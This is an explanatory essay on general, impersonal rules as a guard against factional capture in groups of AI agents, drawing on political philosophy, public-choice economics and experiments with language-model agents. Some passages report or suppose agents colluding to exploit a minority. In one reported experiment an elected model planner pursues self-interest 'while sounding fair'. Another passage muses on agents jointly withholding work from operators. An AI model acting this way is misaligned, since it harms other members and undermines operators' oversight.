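# General and impersonal rules as a defense against factional capture in AI collectives

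## What a general rule is and what capture by a faction means

A generality constraint is a rule that forbids a group from making rules aimed at particular members and allows only rules that name nobody and apply to everyone alike. Philosophers have defended versions of this constraint for states since the eighteenth century, as a way to stop whoever controls the legislature from singling out an opponent. The same constraint could apply to groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) that share resources and vote on how to divide them. However, almost all of the reasoning behind it concerns people, and its application to software is so far mostly inference.

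Suppose five agents, A to E, share 100 units of computing time a week, starting with 20 each. They decide by majority vote, and one week A, B and C pass a rule that gives D nothing and divides the budget equally among the other four. D falls from 20 units to zero, and the others rise to 25, including E, which voted against the rule.

The five agents form an *AI collective*, a group of AI agents that share resources or tasks under common rules, made either by the agents themselves or by someone else, such as the company that runs them. A, B and C are a *faction*, a subset of members who act together for their own benefit at the expense of the rest. Their vote is an example of *factional capture*, in which a faction uses the group's rule-making or enforcement to benefit itself at others' expense. They did this by passing a *targeted rule*, one that singles out particular members by name or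 description. A generality constraint would have made their vote void.

### Four requirements and four rules

How much a generality constraint forbids depends on how strictly one takes the word "general". There are four possible requirements, each added to the ones before it. The weakest, *no names*, is that a rule may not mention any member by name or account number. The second, *no closed classes*, is that a rule may not use a category that nobody can enter or leave after the group makes the rule. The third, *anonymity*, is a formal property requiring that if two members' identities are swapped, along with everything else about them, their outcomes swap too and nothing else changes. The strictest, *equal effect*, is that a rule's benefits and burdens must fall on all members alike.

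Here is how four possible rules for the five agents fare.

| Rule | No names | No closed classes | Anonymity | Equal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Agent D gets nothing" | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| "Agents registered before Tuesday get nothing" | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| "The agent with the lowest balance gets nothing" | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| "Every agent gets the same share" | passes | passes | passes | passes |

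Suppose the faction passes the Tuesday rule on a Wednesday, when only D had registered by Monday. No agent can register retroactively, so the rule will only ever apply to D. This is *disguised targeting*, the use of a rule that names nobody but is worded to cover only the intended targets. If the group had adopted the same rule a week earlier, agents could still have chosen whether to fall under it. American courts deal with the same trick when they apply the constitutional ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial.

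Anonymity needs a more exact statement. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) list what each of n members does or reports under the rule, and let the rule f turn that list into a list of outcomes, f(x) = (f₁(x), …, fₙ(x)). Let π be any reshuffling of the members, and write πx for the list in which member π(i) has the entry that used to belong to member i. The rule is anonymous if

f(πx) = π f(x) for every x and every π.

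In words, permuting the inputs permutes the outputs in the same way. So two members with identical inputs must receive the same outcome, because swapping them leaves the list x, and therefore the outcomes, unchanged.

The lowest-balance rule passes when balances are the inputs. Suppose A holds 40 units, B 35, C 30, D 5 and E 20. D gets nothing and the others get 25 each. If A and D exchange balances, A gets nothing and D gets 25. In a tie, all the tied members get nothing. But the exchange is hypothetical. If D does the heaviest work and ends every week with the least left over, and everyone knows it, then a vote for this rule is a vote to cut off D. The rule also tends to keep D the poorest, because D enters the next week with at most 5 units, while E, the next poorest, would have to use more than 40 of its 45 units to fall below D.

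A drafter who knows D's balance can target D more effectively with the rule "Any agent holding exactly 5 units gets nothing," which satisfies the formula under every permutation and affects only D. Anonymity guarantees equal treatment to members with equal inputs, but it doesn't limit how differently a rule may treat members whose inputs differ. If a member's conduct is distinctive and predictable, drafters can use an anonymous rule to give that member almost any outcome they like.

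Whether a rule satisfies the formula also depends on what counts as an input. The table treats registration dates as fixed background, so the Tuesday rule fails because D gets nothing whatever D does. If the dates are part of x and are permuted along with everything else, the rule passes. The ban on closed classes should therefore remain a separate requirement. Otherwise, a faction could make a targeted rule anonymous by including enough of its victim's history in the inputs. Conversely, a rule can fail the formula without using a name or a closed class. If a rule serves the longest-standing member first whenever two requests tie, two agents that send identical requests fare differently, but the class of seniors is not closed, because juniors join it as others leave.

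Requiring equal effect closes these gaps, but somebody has to choose how to measure the effect, and a faction can vote on that choice as easily as on anything else. The rule "Every agent gets the same share" is equal in units of computing time. If A's job needs 10 units and D's needs 60, a share of 20 lets A finish but lets D complete only a third of its job. Equalizing finished work instead would require giving them different shares.

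### Rousseau, Hayek and Rawls

Rousseau held that laws must be general. In the chapter *Law* of *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that law considers its subjects as a body and actions in the abstract, "never a particular person or action". In his view, a law may create privileges, set up classes of citizens with qualifications for each, or establish a hereditary monarchy, but it may not name the people who receive the privileges, appoint the members of the classes, or choose the king.

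Rousseau reasoned that when the whole people decides about one of its parts, it splits into two unequal parties, that part and everyone else, and the will of one is no longer general in relation to the other. The vote against D fits this description well enough. When the whole people decides for the whole people, there is no such split, and Rousseau concluded that a law cannot be unjust, since nobody is unjust to himself. But general wording is not enough to prevent the split. Rousseau allows laws to lay down qualifications, which would permit a qualification that only one citizen meets, and such a law divides the people again without naming anyone.

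Hayek, the economist whose *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) is the main modern statement of the idea, recognized this difficulty. He described ideal law as a standing command to unknown people about conditions that may occur anywhere and at any time, and he held that it should single out no specific person or group. He argued that people who obey such a law are not serving another's will, because the lawgiver did not know of them or their circumstances. But he admitted that a legislature can keep narrowing a class in abstract terms until it holds a single known individual. His example is the German tariff of 1902, still in force in 1936, which set a special rate of duty for brown or dappled cows reared at least 300 meters above sea level that spent at least a month each summer at 800 meters or more. This description let Germany avoid a most-favored-nation obligation, a promise to give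 one trading partner any concession it gives another.

Hayek conceded that nobody had found an entirely satisfactory criterion for which classifications are acceptable, and he dismissed the usual formula, that a law must not draw irrelevant distinctions, as little more than evading the issue. *The Constitution of Liberty* offers two working tests. The first is whether majorities both inside and outside the singled-out group favor the distinction. If both do, it presumably serves both groups; if only insiders do, it is privilege; and if only outsiders do, it is discrimination. The lowest-balance rule fails this test because D opposes it and the other four favor it. Used as a voting procedure, the test would give every singled-out group a veto, so a group of one could block any rule that burdened it, including a deserved penalty. The second test is foreseeability: equality before the law is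 incompatible with helping or harming known people in a predictable way. This test identifies what is wrong with the lowest-balance rule more directly than anonymity can, but it depends on what the rule's drafters could foresee, which no one can determine from the text.

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) applied the idea to the basic principles of a society rather than to its statutes. Section 23 requires such principles to be general, universal in application, public, able to rank conflicting claims, and final. A principle is general if one can state it without proper names or "rigged definite descriptions". A definite description is a phrase that picks out exactly one thing, such as "the agent that registered before Tuesday", and it is rigged when its author chose it to stand in for a name. "Everyone is to serve Pericles' interests" is universal, since everyone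 could act on it, but it names Pericles, so it is not general.

Rawls did not say how to tell a rigged description from an honest one, citing deep philosophical difficulties. The book's examples show how hard the line is to draw. Rawls counted Locke's principle that a created being must obey its creator as perfectly general, even though God is its only beneficiary in Locke's world. He also allowed that a general principle may cover only a restricted class, such as people with a certain hair color, but his separate condition of universality excludes such a principle.

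Rawls's scheme protects minorities mostly through a "veil of ignorance" rather than through the wording of its principles. The people who choose the principles do not know their own place in society or their talents, so even someone who could get the others to agree "does not know how to tailor principles to his advantage". Members of an AI collective who can see one another's balances and workloads have no such veil, so the ban on rigged descriptions has to protect minorities without it.

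### General and oppressive

An older and blunter objection is that a law can be general in every formal sense and still do harm. Hamowy (1981), in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, a review first printed in 1961, pointed out that Hayek's rule of law would permit a statute enslaving every male citizen for two years at some point between the ages of 18 and 36. Hamowy noted that conscription was already such a statute and that Hayek had accepted it. The government could also interfere with most other basic freedoms, as long as it interfered with everyone's. By 1978 Hamowy had gone further, arguing in *Law and the Liberal Society* (Hamowy, 1978) that government under Hayek's rule of law guarantees personal freedom no better than government with broad discretionary powers.

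Most reviewers of the book shared the basic objection, as Hamowy reports in his introduction to the definitive edition of Hayek. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, whom Hamowy quotes there, offered a useful way to measure the harm. Because a person can take only one action, the harm of a prohibition is the difference between the forbidden action and the best one remaining, however many others it leaves open. By that measure, one member can lose nothing under a general rule while another loses almost everything. If the five agents ban jobs longer than an hour, A, whose jobs take ten minutes, loses nothing, while D, whose jobs take six hours, can't run any of them. Anatole France made the same point when he mocked the majestic equality of laws that forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

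Hayek had already argued in the book that general rules bind the people who make them, so a majority is unlikely to forbid what its own members want to do if nobody can grant exceptions. He added that even the Scottish Sabbath, though irksome, was mild compared with what legislatures have imposed on selected groups. In *Freedom and Coercion*, a reply to Hamowy first printed in 1961, the same year as the review, Hayek (1981) conceded that general rules leave room for "highly oppressive rules on some dissenting group", above all in religion. He still thought them the best protection yet devised against administrative despotism, provided that the only purpose of a coercive rule was to prevent worse coercion. Inspecting a rule's form cannot establish whether it meets that condition, because the condition concerns the rule's purpose.

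The answer is good to the extent that the members of a group resemble one another. Nearly any general rule would affect five copies of the same model with the same task about equally, so a majority of them could not hurt the others without hurting itself. Once the tasks differ, as they do for A and D, the majority can hurt the others by forbidding things it never wanted to do itself. A faction that controls enforcement can also leave a general rule unchanged and make exceptions for everyone but D.

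John Gray (1982), who had earlier sided with the critics, tried to defend Hayek in a different way in *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*. Gray quotes Hamowy's remark that a drafter can always find descriptive terms that fit only one person or group, and replies that Hayek's test was never purely formal and derives from Kant's demand that one be able to will a rule for everybody. On Gray's reading, this requires lawmakers to ignore mere differences of identity, put themselves in the place of those the rule affects, and stay neutral between people's tastes and ideals. Such a test would block the one-hour limit. But putting oneself in another's place requires judging a rule's effects, which a legislature, or a program that screens proposed rules for names, may do badly or not do at all. Gray's defense saves Hayek's principle by changing it from a requirement of anonymity to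 something close to a requirement of equal effect.

### Stability and protection

Hayek and Hamowy argued about whether general rules protect people. Economists have made a separate claim, that general rules make majority voting more stable. Without them, a group that divides a budget by majority vote can fall into a *majority cycle*, in which each winning proposal can lose to another, so no outcome is stable. Suppose A, B and C split the 100 units among themselves at about 33 each. D and E can offer C 40 and take 30 each, which wins by three votes to two. A can then offer D and E 35 each and keep 30, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. James Buchanan and Roger Congleton (1998), who extended Hayek's principle from law to politics, used a model of majority voting to argue that government should do whatever it does generally and without discrimination.

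The two claims need separate evidence, because a stable rule can still severely harm a minority. The one-hour limit takes everything from D and nothing from the other four members, so they have no reason to reopen the question. In the cycle, by contrast, D is excluded from one division of the budget but included in the next.

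## Buchanan and Congleton's majority game

The economic case for general rules comes mainly from *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), in which Buchanan and Congleton propose adding a generality constraint to the constitution and otherwise keeping majority voting. They appeal partly to fairness but mostly to efficiency, because a majority that can't discriminate wastes less of everyone's resources. They model human voters and assume only that people vote for whatever leaves them better off. Experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents exploit minorities in the same way.

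Buchanan and Congleton set out the argument in payoff matrices, tables that show what each player gets from each combination of choices. In a small example with the same structure, two groups of voters, Row and Column, can each pay for a shared service. Each payment costs the paying group 6 units and gives each group 4 units of benefit. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column pays | Column is exempt |
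|---|---|---|
| Row pays | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| Row is exempt | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If each group decides for itself, neither pays, because refusing saves 6 units and forgoes only 4, whatever the other group does. Both then get 0, though each would get 2 if both paid. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the textbook solution is compulsory taxation. But under majority rule the larger group decides for both, so it can pick any cell in the table. If Row is the majority, it exempts itself and taxes Column, so Row gains 4 and Column loses 2.

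A generality constraint removes the two cells in which one group pays and the other doesn't. Row still has the majority and is just as selfish, but it can now choose only between a payoff of 2 and a payoff of 0. It chooses 2, and Column also gets 2, which raises the total from 2 to 4.

When Row is in the majority, accepting the constraint lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. If it expects to be in the majority with probability p, its average payoff under discrimination is 4p − 2(1 − p), which exceeds 2 only when p is above two thirds. So two groups that take turns in power both do better under the constraint, while a group that expects to rule almost permanently does worse. Buchanan made a similar point about rotation in *Response to Comments* (2005), part of a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argued that when every interest group seeks favors, none of them can end up better off,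 and their efforts use up resources.

So the best time to adopt the constraint is before anyone knows who will be in the majority. Niclas Berggren, writing in The Independent Review (2014), traces this idea to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan's earlier book with Gordon Tullock, which argues that people choosing rules for many areas of life over a long period can't easily tell which rules will favor them. But Berggren also notes that people who seek favors in everyday politics might seek them when writing the constitution too, and that it isn't clear where the norm that would restrain them comes from. The operator of an AI collective can avoid this difficulty by fixing the constraint before the agents start work.

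### Dividing 90 units

Three voters are enough for a majority cycle. Agents A, B and C have 90 units to divide, and A and B begin by voting for (45, 45, 0). C offers B 50 units and keeps 40, so (0, 50, 40) wins with the votes of B and C. A then offers C 45 and keeps 45, so (45, 0, 45) wins with the votes of A and C. B can then offer A 50 and keep 40, and so on without end.

A majority can overturn any division of the 90 units, because at least one agent holds something and the other two can vote to take it and split it between them. Even (30, 30, 30) loses to (45, 45, 0).

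If shares must be equal, the agents vote only on how much of the 90 units to hand out, and all three prefer 30 each to any smaller amount. That division wins unanimously, and no permitted proposal can beat it. The cycle disappears because the constraint removes everything the agents disagreed about.

This works only if two conditions hold. The first is that an ordinary majority cannot abolish the constraint, because A and B would each gain 15 units by abolishing it and passing (45, 45, 0).

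The constraint has to require equal effect, because anonymity is too weak. If A and B run short jobs and C runs long ones, the rule "Agents with short jobs share the budget equally" is anonymous, yet it gives A and B 45 each and C nothing. C can then propose a classification that groups it with B, and the cycle starts again with descriptions in place of names. American state legislatures used classifications in much this way after their constitutions banned special laws.

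### A project that loses 10 units

A majority can also make the whole group poorer. Suppose a project costs each of three agents 30 units and yields benefits of 40 to A, 40 to B and nothing to C. A and B gain 10 each and C loses 30. The project passes by two votes to one, although the group loses 10 overall.

If the benefits must be equal too, each agent contributes 30 units and gets back 80/3, or about 26.7. All three lose about 3.3 units, so they all vote no. In general, when n members equally share a project's value V and cost K, each gains (V − K)/n. This is positive exactly when the project is worth more than it costs, so self-interested members approve worthwhile projects and reject wasteful ones.

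Without the constraint, A and B will vote for any project that gives each of them more than 30 units, so a project worth just over 60 can pass even though it costs 90. In a large group, a bare majority can pass projects worth only a little over half their cost.

Neither equal charges alone nor equal benefits alone prevent this. If the benefits are equal but C pays the entire 90, A and B gain about 26.7 each and vote yes. Buchanan complained in *Three Amendments* (2005), which opened the Cato Unbound debate, that the framers of the American Constitution saw the danger of discrimination in taxes but did not guard against it in spending.

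The result depends on members receiving equal *value*, not just equal quantities. If the project is a network upgrade that gives every agent the same extra speed, C may have no use for it. The benefits are then 40, 40 and 0 again, and the wasteful project passes under a rule that treats everyone identically. To block it, someone would have to know what the upgrade is worth to each agent, and A and B have a reason to exaggerate its value to C.

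### What equal treatment leaves open

Buchanan and Congleton don't insist on strictly equal payments. For taxes and transfers, Berggren explains, they favor a single tax rate on all income, with no exemptions, and an equal cash payment to every citizen. Say agents A, B and C earn 100, 50 and 30 units. A 20 percent tax raises 36 units and each agent gets 12 back, so A loses 8, B gains 2 and C gains 6. B and C would gain more from a higher rate, as long as A kept earning as much. At 100 percent, everyone ends up with 60 units. Under this rule B and C can't push A's income below their own, but they can still take 40 units from A.

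A uniform charge can be harsh in the opposite direction. Judge Alex Kozinski's *Reply to Buchanan* (2005) gives the example of a $10,000 head tax, which some people would find trivial and others crushing.

Cycles can also return when general rules differ in kind. Suppose the three agents have agreed to buy one improvement for everybody: more memory, a faster network or longer storage. A ranks them in that order. B puts the network first, then storage, then memory, and C puts storage first, then memory, then the network. Memory beats the network with the votes of A and C, the network beats storage with those of A and B, and storage beats memory with those of B and C. Every option gives all three agents the same thing, but whichever one they choose, a majority prefers another.

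The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a stronger result in 1976. In his model, proposals vary along two or more dimensions, such as memory and network speed, and each voter prefers proposals closer to a personal ideal. Unless the ideals are arranged in an unusually symmetrical way, a series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other, provided voters choose the option they like better at each step. Whoever decides the order of the votes can then lead the group to almost any outcome. In an AI collective, a faction or the agent that schedules the proposals might control that order, and the faction could get its way without proposing a targeted rule. The equal-shares rule worked because it left only one dimension, on which everybody agreed.

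The constraint also blocks some sets of targeted measures that would help everyone. Suppose each agent has a project that costs the group 30 units, charged at 10 each, and is worth 40 to that agent and nothing to the others. Each project fails by two votes to one, but if all three pass together, every agent pays 30 and gains 40. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock saw a reasonably strong ethical case for some vote trading of this kind, since a minority often cares much more about an issue than the majority does. But A and B could also trade votes and leave C out, in which case they would gain 20 each and C would lose 20. The constraint forbids both deals if it applies to each project separately. It would allow the three-way deal and forbid the two-way one if it applied to whole packages, but someone would then have to decide what counts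 as a package and value everything in it.

A faction can also look for an advantage in matters the constraint doesn't cover. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that its author drafted with an AI model, imagines equally brilliant artificial minds, none of them malicious, sharing a limited supply of computing power. One agent gets slightly ahead and uses its lead to acquire more. When the society caps each agent's computing power, the advantage moves to better data, more efficient algorithms, control of the physical machines, or influence over who writes the rules. The essay recommends a separate check on each source of advantage. It is a thought experiment and offers no measurements, but the same problem could arise in dividing the 90 units, because A and B could accept equal shares of computing time and vote themselves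 first access to the data.

### Rules without an outside enforcer

The argument so far assumes that somebody enforces the constraint. A platform can do this in code by refusing to execute rules that fail a test. But its operator might belong to the faction or favor it, and then the members need some other protection. Political economists have studied the same problem in rulers, who have nobody above them to enforce limits on their power.

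In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Barry Weingast treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler faces two groups and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. The ruler can take from either group. A group loses something by challenging the ruler, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join in.

To see why the ruler divides them, suppose the groups are farmers and traders, the ruler takes 10 units from the farmers, and each group loses 2 units by challenging him. Farmers who challenge alone lose 12. The traders have lost nothing and would lose 2 by defending the farmers, so if the game is played only once, they do not challenge him. If it is repeated, they may expect the ruler to take 10 from them in every later round once the groups stop defending each other. If each round leads to another with probability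 δ, they can expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds. Defending the farmers is worthwhile when 10δ/(1 − δ) is more than 2, or when δ is above one sixth.

Mutual defense is only one possible equilibrium, a pattern of behavior that nobody gains by abandoning alone. In another, both groups submit. The groups also have to agree on what counts as a violation, and a constitution helps by stating this in advance. A general limit makes agreement easier because the traders can recognize a taking from the farmers as a breach of the rule that also protects traders.

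An agent created for one task and then deleted has a δ of zero and no reason to defend anyone. Agents that keep their memory and return to the same budget every week are more like Weingast's citizens. The model's other main assumption, that the ruler needs the citizens' support, is harder to satisfy, since an operator that can shut down, retrain or replace the agents may not need theirs.

*What is Law?* (2012), by Gillian Hadfield and Weingast, models law without a ruler. People deter wrongdoing by punishing it together, as when buyers boycott a seller who has cheated one of them. A boycott fails if too few join, and the buyers may have different ideas of what cheating is. An institution solves the problem by supplying a common logic for classifying conduct as wrongful or not. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the needs of collective punishment explain why law tends to be general, impersonal,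 open in its procedures and stable. Buyers give something up when they boycott, and they have little reason to do so if the classification depends on who the victim is, because it might not cover their own complaints.

Copies of one language model might agree on a classification more easily than people would, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes. Punishment is less likely to work, because an agent can't join a boycott if its instructions require it to serve every request, and a punished agent might escape by registering under a new name.

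Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, in *A Theory of Equality Before the Law* (2021), ask why an elite that controls the means of violence would submit to the punishments it imposes on others. In their model, members of a society meet repeatedly, and each benefits from the others' effort. Both the prospect of future cooperation and the threat of coercion can motivate effort. An elite exempt from coercion puts in less effort, which makes cooperating with it less rewarding for everyone else. Making the elite liable to the same punishments raises its effort, and the others then work harder in return. Under some conditions, the elite gains more from their extra effort than it loses by giving up its exemption. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find this more likely when the elite is large and when effort is more productive.

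An AI operator, or an agent in charge of others, can get more work out of its subordinates simply by changing their instructions. It does not need to win their cooperation by accepting the same penalties, so the mechanism fails unless the subordinates can withhold effort.

In each model, members are safe because others need their support, their help with punishment or their work. People are usually hard to replace in these roles, but a collective that can start a new copy of an agent within seconds has much less reason to protect the existing one. Designers might also hesitate to build in the capacity these models rely on, because agents that can jointly withhold work from an operator who breaks the rules could also withhold it from one who follows them.

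### Writing generality into a constitution

In *Three Amendments*, Buchanan proposed adding the generality constraint to the American Constitution, using wording that Hayek suggested in a 1978 interview. Congress would have no power to authorize "any discriminatory measures of coercion". Buchanan thought the amendment might justify a uniform income tax without deductions or credits. Programs would have to extend benefits to all members of the polity, and cash transfers would go to everyone in equal amounts. The amendment would rule out programs that select people by ethnicity, location, occupation, industry or activity.

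Buchanan allowed for pensions, because everybody grows old and nobody can manipulate their age. Aid to blind, deaf or disabled people was harder to classify, and he admits in the essay that "no hard and fast line can be drawn". The age test has no obvious equivalent among software agents. An agent may never become the next model version, and it might reset its time since registration by registering again.

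Akhil Reed Amar, a constitutional scholar at Yale, asked in *Reply to Buchanan* (2005) what the amendment would add to the Equal Protection Clause. He suspected that it would prohibit a tax exemption for income below the poverty line and perhaps aid to impoverished orphans. He also notes that emancipation in the 1860s, without compensation even for loyal slaveholders, was a massive redistribution that might seem to violate the principle. Emancipation is the most telling of these cases because it took a great deal from one identifiable class to end that class's domination of another. Under a constraint based only on who loses from a measure, emancipation is indistinguishable from a faction robbing its opponents.

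Kozinski objected that all government action discriminates. Criminal law discriminates against people who commit certain acts, and a bridge benefits people who live near it more than others. He thought it practically impossible to specify in the amendment which distinctions serve the public interest. Without that, judges would have to decide case by case, even on whether the government could help rebuild New Orleans after a hurricane. In *Response to Comments*, Buchanan accepted that the role of judges might grow, and preferred judges who look for criteria of nondiscrimination to judges who let Congress finance "bridges to nowhere".

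Kozinski also argued that only a country that hardly needed the amendment would adopt it. This is a serious problem for a democracy, where the voters whom the amendment would restrain have to approve it. It is much less serious for an AI collective whose operator writes the rules before the agents have any votes. The objection about judges still applies, since a person or program has to decide which distinctions between agents are acceptable.

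Eighteen years later the economist Andrew Young returned to the debate in *The limits of generality for constitutional design* (2023). Young shares Buchanan's aim but doubts that writing it into the Constitution would achieve it. Words are ambiguous and their meanings change, and people who would benefit from a different reading work to promote it. Young's main example is the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) the Supreme Court used it against a state-granted navigation monopoly. By the 1940s the Court was reading "commerce" as almost any economic activity, and Congress had gained wide power to favor particular interests, though nobody had amended the clause. Reinterpretation can also make a rule more general. Young notes that the First Amendment gave political speech little protection in practice until the twentieth century.

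Young suggests relying more on procedural provisions, which settle who decides and how, than on substantive ones, which state what government may or may not do. (Buchanan had called the three amendments procedural because they leave the size of government open.) A rule that each state has two senators leaves little room for interpretation. State legislatures elected those senators until 1913. Interest groups that wanted popular elections found partial ways around this rule, such as pledges by state legislators, but eventually needed a formal amendment. The case shows that procedural text is hard to reinterpret, but that a determined coalition can replace it.

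Young cites statistical work by Stefan Voigt and Jerg Gutmann, who found that writing property rights into a constitution is not strongly associated with people actually enjoying them, though the association is more meaningful where the judiciary is strongly independent. This supports the view that a substantive promise needs an institution to enforce it, but it does not directly compare generality clauses with procedural checks. Young claims only that the procedural route "may be more fruitful".

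Software strengthens the case for procedure in one respect. A program can check whether four of five agents approved a rule, but deciding whether the rule is discriminatory takes judgment. If a language model makes that judgment, a faction can try to sway the model by how it words its proposals, much as American interest groups have tried to sway the courts. But counting votes is simple only if each member has one vote and nobody can create extra members.

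The most direct procedural substitute for a generality constraint is a minority veto. *Calhoun's concurrent majority as a generality norm* (Salter 2015) argues that such a veto can put Buchanan and Congleton's principle into practice. With a veto, C could have blocked both the division (45, 45, 0) and the project that lost 10 units, without anyone having to define discrimination. But C could also refuse every division that gave it less than 60 of the 90 units. Amar raised this danger against another of Buchanan's proposals, a three-quarters vote for deficit spending. Amar recalled Benjamin Franklin's complaint that the colonial governor of Pennsylvania had used the veto to extort money from the legislature. The veto also protects whichever minority holds it. John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina senator who developed the theory of the concurrent majority, was defending the slaveholding states,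 which could have used a veto to block emancipation.

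## Language-model agents under equal and unequal rules

Buchanan and Congleton assume that a majority exploits a minority whenever the rules allow it. Only a few experiments show whether groups of language-model agents behave this way, and none of them includes a ban on targeted rules. In one, the agents elect whoever sets their taxes. The others compare equal rules with unequal ones.

### Electing a tax planner

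Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, simulated an economy in which a language model plays each worker. Each worker has a skill level and a short biography, such as a startup founder who resents taxes or a teacher who favors them. Workers choose their hours, and their income is their skill level multiplied by those hours. A planner, also a language model, sets a tax rate for each income bracket and keeps the rates fixed for a "tax year" long enough for the workers to adjust. The program then returns the revenue to all workers in equal shares, so the planner can tax brackets differently but can't favor anyone when the revenue is distributed.

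In the version with elections, the workers vote every tax year on who will be planner, after each candidate has published a tax schedule and its reasoning. One candidate planned to cut the middle rates, which would protect its own money for reinvestment "while sounding fair to the median voter". *Simulating Tax Policy* (Kleiner, 2025), a Princeton thesis by one of the same researchers, describes an earlier version in more detail. In that version, the winning worker continues to work while in office and does not have to keep its promises. Its instructions are to maximize social welfare, which the program calculates as the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's income, so low earners count for more.

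Karten and colleagues describe two runs with elections. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's stayed about 25 percent lower. Karten and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the masses". In a group of 100, the planner changed almost every tax year, and social welfare jumped when a planner found a good tax schedule and drifted when one chose badly. That turnover resembles a majority cycle, but it could also occur if voters were just trying out candidates.

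One run of each size is weak evidence, and both used the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The runs also differed in more than group size. The three workers lost utility whenever the taxes conflicted with their biographies, whereas the paper's other experiments with the larger group's three-bracket schedule use workers who care only about income and hours. Published platforms may also affect turnover. In the main runs of Kleiner's thesis, which all had 100 agents, leaders changed more often when candidates published platforms than when they did not.

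### Taxing a minority through brackets

A planner can single out a minority without naming anyone. Suppose three agents earn 40, 50 and 100, and the planner taxes income above 60 at 50 percent and divides the revenue equally among them. Only the third agent pays the tax, which comes to 20. Each agent gets back 6.67, so the first two gain that amount and the third loses 13.33. The rule fails only the requirement of equal effect. It contains no names or closed classes, and it is anonymous because two agents who exchanged incomes would also exchange tax bills.

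The first two agents could take more from the third. If they lowered the threshold to 50 and raised the rate to 100 percent, and the third agent still earned 100, it would lose 33.33 and end up with 66.67, the same as the second agent. A threshold of 40 would bring all three agents to 63.33, but the second agent would then be 3.33 worse off than with a threshold of 50. No schedule could push the third agent below 63.33, because with equal rebates a tax rate of at most 100 percent cannot reverse the order of two incomes. As long as no rate is negative, the equal rebate also ensures that the lowest earner never loses on net, because that agent pays at most the average tax and gets the average tax back.

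A majority that could also choose who receives the money would gain more. If only agents earning less than 60 shared the revenue, the first two would gain 10 each and the third would lose 20. But an equal rebate protects a high earner less as the group grows. A lone taxpayer gets back a third of its tax in a group of three, and a hundredth in a group of 100.

By the definition used here, the tax is capture rather than ordinary redistribution if the first two agents chose the threshold together because they knew that only the third earned more than 60. However, agents that did not know what they would earn might have chosen the same tax as insurance. If each had an equal chance of each income, the tax would leave their average income unchanged and narrow the range of outcomes from 40–100 to 46.67–86.67. The insurance argument is much weaker when the same agent always earns the most. In *LLM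 Economist*, each worker's skill stays fixed for the whole run, so a worker can leave the top bracket by working less but cannot trade places with a more skilled worker.

We can't tell from the tax schedule alone which of these happened. A planner who sincerely wanted to help low earners might have picked the same numbers, and the simulation's welfare formula rewards planners for doing so. Changes in the threshold over time would be better evidence. If the second agent's income rose to 70 and the majority promptly moved the threshold to 70, the majority would be setting the rule to suit its own interests. Buchanan and Congleton's flat tax prevents this, though at about 36 percent, with equal rebates, it would also cost the third agent 13.33.

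The arithmetic also makes the three-worker election harder to interpret. In the version Kleiner describes, every tax rate lies between 0 and 100 percent. If the later version had the same limits, taxes could not have changed the order of the workers' incomes. The third worker may have earned the least before tax, in which case it got back at least as much as it paid. Otherwise, its income was no lower than at least one other worker's, and it was worse off because it worked longer hours or disliked the taxes. Dislike alone could explain a gap of this size, because a mismatch of one bracket halves a worker's utility, so a worker dissatisfied half the time would average 25 percent less.

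The majority may still have harmed the third worker. Two higher earners could have kept taxes lower than a poor worker wanted, or two workers with short hours could have lived partly on rebates paid for by a harder-working one. Karten and colleagues do not distinguish between these explanations, and they do not describe a comparison run with the same three workers under an unelected planner.

### A redistribution rule that ignores identity

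Three years earlier, a team mostly from DeepMind had trained a redistribution rule that could not recognize individual players. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people played in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, which was 10 in the equal condition and between 2 and 8 otherwise. Everyone chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a redistribution rule paid it out. After ten rounds under each of two rules, the players voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

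The researchers trained a neural network to win these votes, using simulated players that imitated human behavior. The network's inputs are each player's endowment and contribution in the current round, and it has no memory of earlier rounds. It processes every player's numbers with the same functions, so swapping two players' numbers swaps their payouts. Koster and colleagues call the network "slot equivariant", which means that it formally satisfies anonymity. Some learned auctions use the same principle.

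Human players preferred the learned rule to all three standard alternatives. It won 66.2 percent of the votes against equal division of the fund and 60.8 percent against returning to each player 1.6 times their own contribution. It won 54.5 percent against the closest rival, which paid players according to the *fraction* of their endowment that they contributed. Under the most unequal endowments, its share against this rival was 47.4 percent, a statistical tie. The learned rule also won 62.4 percent against rules applied by trained human referees.

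Under the closest rival rule, a rich player can lose coins by contributing. If one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and everyone contributes everything, the 16 coins grow to 25.6. Each player receives 6.4 because all four contributed the same fraction of their coins. The rich player therefore loses 3.6 coins, while each of the others gains 4.4. In the experiments, the rich player contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer. The learned rule follows a broadly similar principle, but it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of what they have.

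A second version of the network shows that anonymity does little to protect a minority. Koster and colleagues trained it the same way, but with simulated players that rationally maximized their own returns. When endowments were unequal, the resulting rule neglected the rich player and paid mainly the other three. The players were anonymous, but the rich player could be singled out by endowment.

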